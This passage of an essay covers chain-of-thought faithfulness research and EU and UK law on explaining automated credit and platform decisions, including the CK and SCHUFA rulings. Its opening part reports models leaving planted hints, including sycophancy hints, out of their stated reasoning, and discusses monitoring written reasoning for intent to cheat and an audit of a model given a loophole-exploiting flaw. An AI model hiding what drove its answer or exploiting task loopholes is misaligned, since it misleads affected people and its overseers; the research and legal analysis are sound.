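The gap between the 89.9% and the 39% for DeepSeek's earlier model is weak evidence that the problem is nearly solved, because both figures depend on how one decides whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also vary with the type of hint, and in another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

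The most worrying type for a lender is the sycophancy hint, which suggests that somebody favours a particular answer. Suppose a loan officer writes "I would turn this one down" in the file, and a language model then refuses an applicant it would otherwise have approved. In Young's tests, the models acknowledged such hints only 53.9% of the time. If lending worked the same way, almost half of the applicants refused because of the note would get an explanation that cited their income or missed payments instead.

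A loan applicant might not see the model's reasoning at all, since a lender would be most likely to put the final answer in a letter. Young's simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it, so the gap doesn't establish his conclusion that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user.

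All these tests use planted hints, which might make models look less faithful than they are. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, and justifying it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

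Baker and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning may remain highly informative for people who monitor the model, even when it is not fully faithful. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a task, a supervisor can stop it, even if the rest of the text is a poor account of what the network computed. This kind of monitoring depends on models continuing to write down their intentions, and in September 2026 OpenAI stated that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

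This defence is of little use to the refused applicant. A supervisor who reads thousands of texts can catch many problems even if the texts are not always informative, but the applicant has only one and needs it to be right. She would do better to ask the lender to run her file again without the loan officer's note.

### Old faults in the newer methods

Madsen and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers might again take faithfulness for granted. They argued that this had already happened with models designed to be interpretable and with post-hoc methods such as saliency maps. In one of the new approaches they discuss, models produce an explanation along with each prediction. Chen and colleagues' results a year later suggest the warning was justified, at least for written reasoning.

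Attribution graphs share some weaknesses with LIME. Both explain a single output using a more readable substitute for the model, and their developers' best-known examples are successes. But an attribution graph describes possible steps inside the network, which researchers can test by switching features on and off. This is an advantage over LIME, but only for prompts whose graphs researchers can interpret.

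A new round of the auditing game also provides some evidence. Amodei reports that one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asked several other teams to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is progress, since Hendrycks and Woodside said in 2022 that the field had failed this sort of test. But Amodei does not say whether those teams would have succeeded without the tools, and he runs the company that developed many of them.

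He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has become less ambitious. It says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. This does not prove that Olah's original plan is impossible, but the people who changed course had worked on it themselves. They also seem to have learned the right lesson from saliency maps, which researchers used for years before anyone tested them properly.

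Even if researchers could label every neuron in a network, they might not be able to predict what it will do. One objection that Hendrycks and Woodside list is that a group of people who each understand one part of a system may not understand the whole.

### Amodei's mortgage example

Amodei writes mainly about catastrophic risks, but he also calls the opacity of AI models "literally a legal blocker" in areas such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations.

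Amodei compares his long-term goal to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of a model's problems. A mortgage lender needs much less. In the United States, for example, it needs the principal reasons for one refusal. An attribution graph might help the lender find them, but somebody would have to translate millions of possible features into a few reasons the applicant could understand and check.

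## What courts and legislators now require, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, Dutch courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union have ruled on what companies must tell people about automated decisions. The cases came from a rejected borrower, the Austrian phone customer, and drivers who found their work through an app.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam district court decided three cases that drivers had brought under the GDPR against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud. The court accepted Uber's claim that its employees had investigated each suspicion, so it found that the decisions were not solely automated and that Article 22 did not apply.

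The drivers did better against Ola, whose software deducted money from their earnings without human review. The court ordered Ola to tell them the main criteria for the deductions and the role these had played, so that they could understand the decisions and check the data behind them.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this in the drivers' favour. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in the fraud decisions. It also treated allocating rides and setting fares as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, and it rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding information.

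The two courts disagreed about the fraud decisions mainly over evidence. The regulators' guidelines had already ruled out token human review, but a driver cannot see whether a review was token, and the appeal court expected Uber to prove that its reviews were not. If other courts take the same approach, a lender that relies on loan officers to keep its decisions outside Article 22 will need records of what the officers looked at and how often they departed from the score.

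### When a score is itself the decision

Companies often split a decision between them. For example, a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank acts on it. In a 2014 case involving the credit bureau SCHUFA, Germany's highest civil court treated only the bank's action as the decision.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

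Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The bureau would have owed her none because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

Suppose the invented lender sold its scores to a bank that refuses nearly everyone below 20. The lender would have made the decision, even though the bank sends the letter. It would need one of the grounds in Article 22 (a contract, a law or the person's consent) and would owe the applicant the explanation. If the bank's staff regularly approved people with a score of 7 because of other evidence, the lender could argue that the bank did not draw strongly on the score. The ruling sets no percentage above which a bank counts as drawing strongly on a score.

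The SCHUFA judgment settled who owes the explanation but not what it must contain. The Court of Justice had suspended the Austrian phone customer's case while it decided SCHUFA. It then asked the court in Vienna whether it still needed an answer, and the Vienna court said it did.

### Five years to enforce a ruling

The Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, had complained to the data protection authority. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed her credit, to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived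 at her score.

That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city declined, saying the agency had already done enough. She then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The information CK had received, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, whereas the profile behind the original refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

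The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. This is the expert's minimum, with the equivalent for the applicant whom the invented lender refused:

| What the person should receive | For the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Her personal data behind each factor | Income €30,000, one year in job, one missed payment |
| The mathematical formula | 0.5 × income + 2 × years in job − 10 × missed payments |
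| The value she received for each factor | 15, 2 and −10 |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | None, because this formula has no bands |

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the information, so Dun & Bradstreet would have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

Such a list would be useful only if it also showed some of the data behind each score, which would disclose other people's information. It could also reveal the formula. The invented lender's rule has three weights, so a reader could calculate them, along with any unknown constant, from her own file and three sufficiently different ones. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know, whether she had to be able to verify it, and what happened if the answer contained trade secrets or third parties'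 data.

### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain that result.

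This went against Wachter and colleagues, who had argued that the article promises only general information about the system. The Court of Justice compared translations of "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had done in 2017. It noted that the Dutch word stresses usefulness, the Spanish word importance, and the English and German words both intelligibility and value. It treated these meanings as complementary.

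The Court relied most clearly on the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets a person express her view of a decision and contest it, and she can't do either properly unless she understands the reasons. The judges also cited Recital 71, the non-binding passage that mentions an explanation. They used it to interpret a binding article, as Selbst and Powles had recommended, rather than as the sole basis for the right. Here they followed the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), written by one of the Court's advisers.

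According to the judgment, a controller's explanation must be concise and intelligible, so it is not enough to hand over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or to describe every step of the process in detail. The judges added that the controller must still explain when the operations are complex. A lender that uses a neural network therefore cannot meet its duty by disclosing the network's weights, or refuse to explain because the network is too complicated.

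The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. An agency that says "We gave your data equal weighting" doesn't satisfy Article 15 if it calculated the score some other way, even if the statement is short, clear and plausible. The Court of Justice said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had obtained the actual profile, and that the "logic involved" would also include an explanation of any difference between that profile and the result it gave CK.

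The judgment gives CK less protection against false explanations than the Vienna court had hoped. That court had warned that the right would be useless if a controller could give false information and the person could not find out. The Court of Justice replied that another part of Article 15 already lets her check that her personal data are correct. It did not add a right to the material she would need to test whether the agency's account of its method was true.

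The judgment is also slightly unclear about how much detail it requires. Its English text requires a description that lets the person understand "which" of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release does not bind the Court, but its wording fits better with a duty to explain the procedure and the result, neither of which a bare list of data would explain.

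### Trade secrets go to a court or regulator

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not permit this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

A controller that considers part of an explanation secret must now give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and can order full or partial disclosure to the person. The GDPR reduces the controller's risk by binding the authority's staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs.

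This is hard to reconcile with the standing permission SCHUFA obtained in 2014 to withhold its formula, weights and comparison groups. But the judgment does not entitle applicants to see them. An authority could allow the invented lender to withhold the 0.5, the 2 and the −10, as long as the lender gives the applicant enough information to understand her refusal and contest it.

The procedure might also help with verification. An authority that has the formula and other people's files can test whether an explanation matches the calculation, which the applicant cannot do. It does not have to wait for the company to claim secrecy, because the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs for its work. But authorities may not have the staff to do this for individual refusals.

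According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the standard. The deadline is easier to enforce than the standard, because the Court of Justice did not specify a method or form of explanation. An agency in this position still has to work out what explanation would be sufficient.

### Would a SHAP list be enough?

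If the invented lender sent the refused applicant a SHAP list, the letter might read, "Compared with our average applicant, your income lowered your score by 5 points, your time in your job by 8 and your missed payment by 5." The letter is concise, and she could read it without training.

The conditional version of SHAP might not correctly show her which data the lender used, because it can assign importance to data that the formula never uses, such as the tax she paid. A lender that sent her those numbers would be misinforming her about something that, under the judgment, she must be able to understand.

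The interventional version avoids this mistake, but it compares her with an average, which the lender's formula doesn't do. The comparison is therefore part of SHAP and not of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Changing the comparison group would change which feature comes first. The list also leaves out the threshold, so she can't tell from it what decided the outcome.

The case for SHAP is even weaker for a neural network, because Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values can leave the recipient with no information about how a sufficiently complex model treats other people. The values could still have legal worth, since Article 15 concerns the recipient's own result. A court could accept a SHAP list as part of an explanation if the lender also stated the comparison group and the threshold, but the list alone would probably not be enough.

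### Counterfactuals have the Court's cautious support

The Court of Justice came close to recommending one kind of explanation. It said that, for profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed almost the same kind of explanation in 2017.

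The endorsement is limited because it leaves the matter to the national court, and because "transparent and intelligible" describes the form of an explanation more than its content. The applicant must still be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and "You would have got the loan with an income of €56,000" leaves out her job and the missed payment. A lender that wants to be safe should list everything the model used and then add several counterfactuals.

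It should also include changes that would *not* have helped, such as removing the missed payment. An ordinary counterfactual search discards such changes because they leave the decision the same. But they are part of "the extent to which a variation" matters, and she would learn from this one that correcting the record won't be enough.

There is a larger mismatch between the judgment and the research on recourse, which looks for changes a person can make. The expert in Vienna listed CK's date of birth, address and sex among her data. A recourse method would hold at least her age and sex fixed, because she can't act on being told that she would have got the contract as a man. But that information would be the most useful part of the letter if she wanted to contest the decision. Because the judgment ties the explanation to the right to contest, a search made for legal purposes should vary the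 features that recourse methods hold fixed.

### Scorecards fit best but reveal most

A lender that uses a scorecard can send the applicant her points for each feature, along with the threshold. These figures describe the procedure the lender actually applied, without approximation.

The court objected to controllers merely handing over a complex formula. That objection does not apply here, because a short sum with a sentence of explanation is not complex and is not merely handed over. Real scorecards have more rows and usually divide each feature into bands, but the lender would not have to send the whole card. For each feature, the applicant's own row and the next better one would show her how the lender scored her and what would have improved the result.

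Secrecy is the difficulty, because a good explanation of a simple model reveals much of the model. A lender that uses a scorecard therefore has more reason to claim a trade secret than one that uses a neural network, whose counterfactuals reveal little. The lender with the scorecard would then have to make that claim before an authority and accept the result.

The judgment does not require lenders to choose interpretable models, although Rudin would like them to, but a lender is in breach if nobody can describe its network's procedure both briefly and truthfully, however accurate the network is. This gives lenders a commercial reason to follow Rudin's argument that they lacked in 2018, at least if they expect applicants to ask for explanations.

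### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty connected with these rules was for unlawful automated decision-making rather than a bad explanation. The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted the complaints to the French authority, which passed them to the Dutch one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

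The complaints concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 by fully automating these decisions, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automation. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

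The authority punished Uber for automating the deactivations and for the missing information. It did not find that Uber had given drivers an unfaithful or unintelligible explanation of a decision. Even a perfect explanation of every deactivation would not have made the deactivations lawful. Regulators may well prefer cases like this one, because proving that no human took part in a decision is much easier than proving that an explanation misdescribes a model.

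### Explanations when a human decides

The GDPR's right to an explanation stops where a human genuinely takes part in the decision. Three newer laws go further.

| Law | Which decisions | What the person can demand | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026, in practice perhaps from 2 December 2027 |
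| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review | From 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive 2024/2831, Article 11 | Decisions that automated systems take or support | An explanation, a contact person and a review, with written reasons for the most serious decisions | By 2 December 2026 |

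Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank would have to explain its decisions even if it bought the model from another company.

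It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. They postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, while most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission had proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk along with the duties. An applicant refused a loan in 2026 could argue that she already has the right, and the lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

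Two further limits reduce Article 86's importance for loans. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person refused a loan by a solely automated decision would rely on the GDPR instead. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the invented lender's staff had chosen the three weights themselves, the formula would probably not be an AI system under the Act, but the GDPR would still apply.

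The Consumer Credit Directive fits the applicant's situation more closely. Its right to an explanation applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a loan officer also takes part. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also have a human review the refusal. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and the national versions could again differ.

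The lender could not meet this duty with an explanation of the model alone. If an officer refused the applicant partly because of the score of 7 and partly because of an unstable employer, a SHAP list or a counterfactual would explain only the score, and the officer would have to give her other reason. A written record of her reasons is probably more useful here than any method for explaining the model.

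The Platform Work Directive is stricter still for people who work through apps. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Software like Uber's could still flag a driver, but it could not permanently deactivate him on its own. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, points out that the directive's data protection concepts rely on the GDPR's definitions. Weakening the GDPR would not repeal the directive's protections, but it could leave workers with fewer ways to get information and evidence.

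### The United Kingdom's reversal

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that version's Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Rijo describes the new articles as going in the opposite direction from the EU, because they now permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where the decisions involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

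In the EU, the hypothetical lender must be able to show that a contract requires automated refusals, that a law authorises them or that the applicant consented. In the UK it no longer needs any of these grounds, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble those in the EU's Article 22, so the UK's change affects a refused applicant less than someone who objects to automated decisions in principle.

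However, she may have a weaker claim to a good explanation, because the judgment in CK's case came after Brexit. British courts may take it into account when they interpret similar wording, but they do not have to follow it.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission also wants to relax Article 22. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the package would change the article from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions. The proposal would keep the three grounds for automation, so it does not go as far as the British reform.

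The more practical change concerns the contract ground, which currently lets a controller automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. Suppose the invented lender receives 20 applications a day. A refused applicant can argue that automation isn't necessary because an officer could easily read them all. Under the proposal, that argument would fail, because automation could count as necessary even where a human could make the same decision.

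EDRi's policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. This seems right as a reading of the proposal, though the necessity test oddly treats a lender with 20 applications more strictly than one with 20,000, when a refusal matters just as much to each applicant. The Commission's change would not by itself remove the duty to explain an automated decision, so it would mainly make more automation lawful. It might also have weakened cases like the one against Uber, which rested on the prohibition.

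Another part of the package could affect explanations more directly, because applicants get them through access requests and the Commission proposed a broad rule that would make such requests much easier to refuse. According to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, a first draft from the governments in the Council of the EU narrowed this rule to people who send many nearly identical requests solely to harm the controller. Under that wording, the rule would not apply to someone asking about one rejected application.

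The same draft, from early 2026, deleted the Commission's change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. The governments agreed on their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by SCL, a British association for technology law, lists amendments on pseudonymised data, scientific research, AI training and excessive requests, but none to Article 22. This suggests that the governments still want to leave the article unchanged, but the summary may be incomplete, and only the text itself can confirm this.

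The European Parliament should adopt its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on netzpolitik.org, and negotiations on the final law cannot begin until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a change, the prohibition in Article 22 and the right that CK won remain in force.
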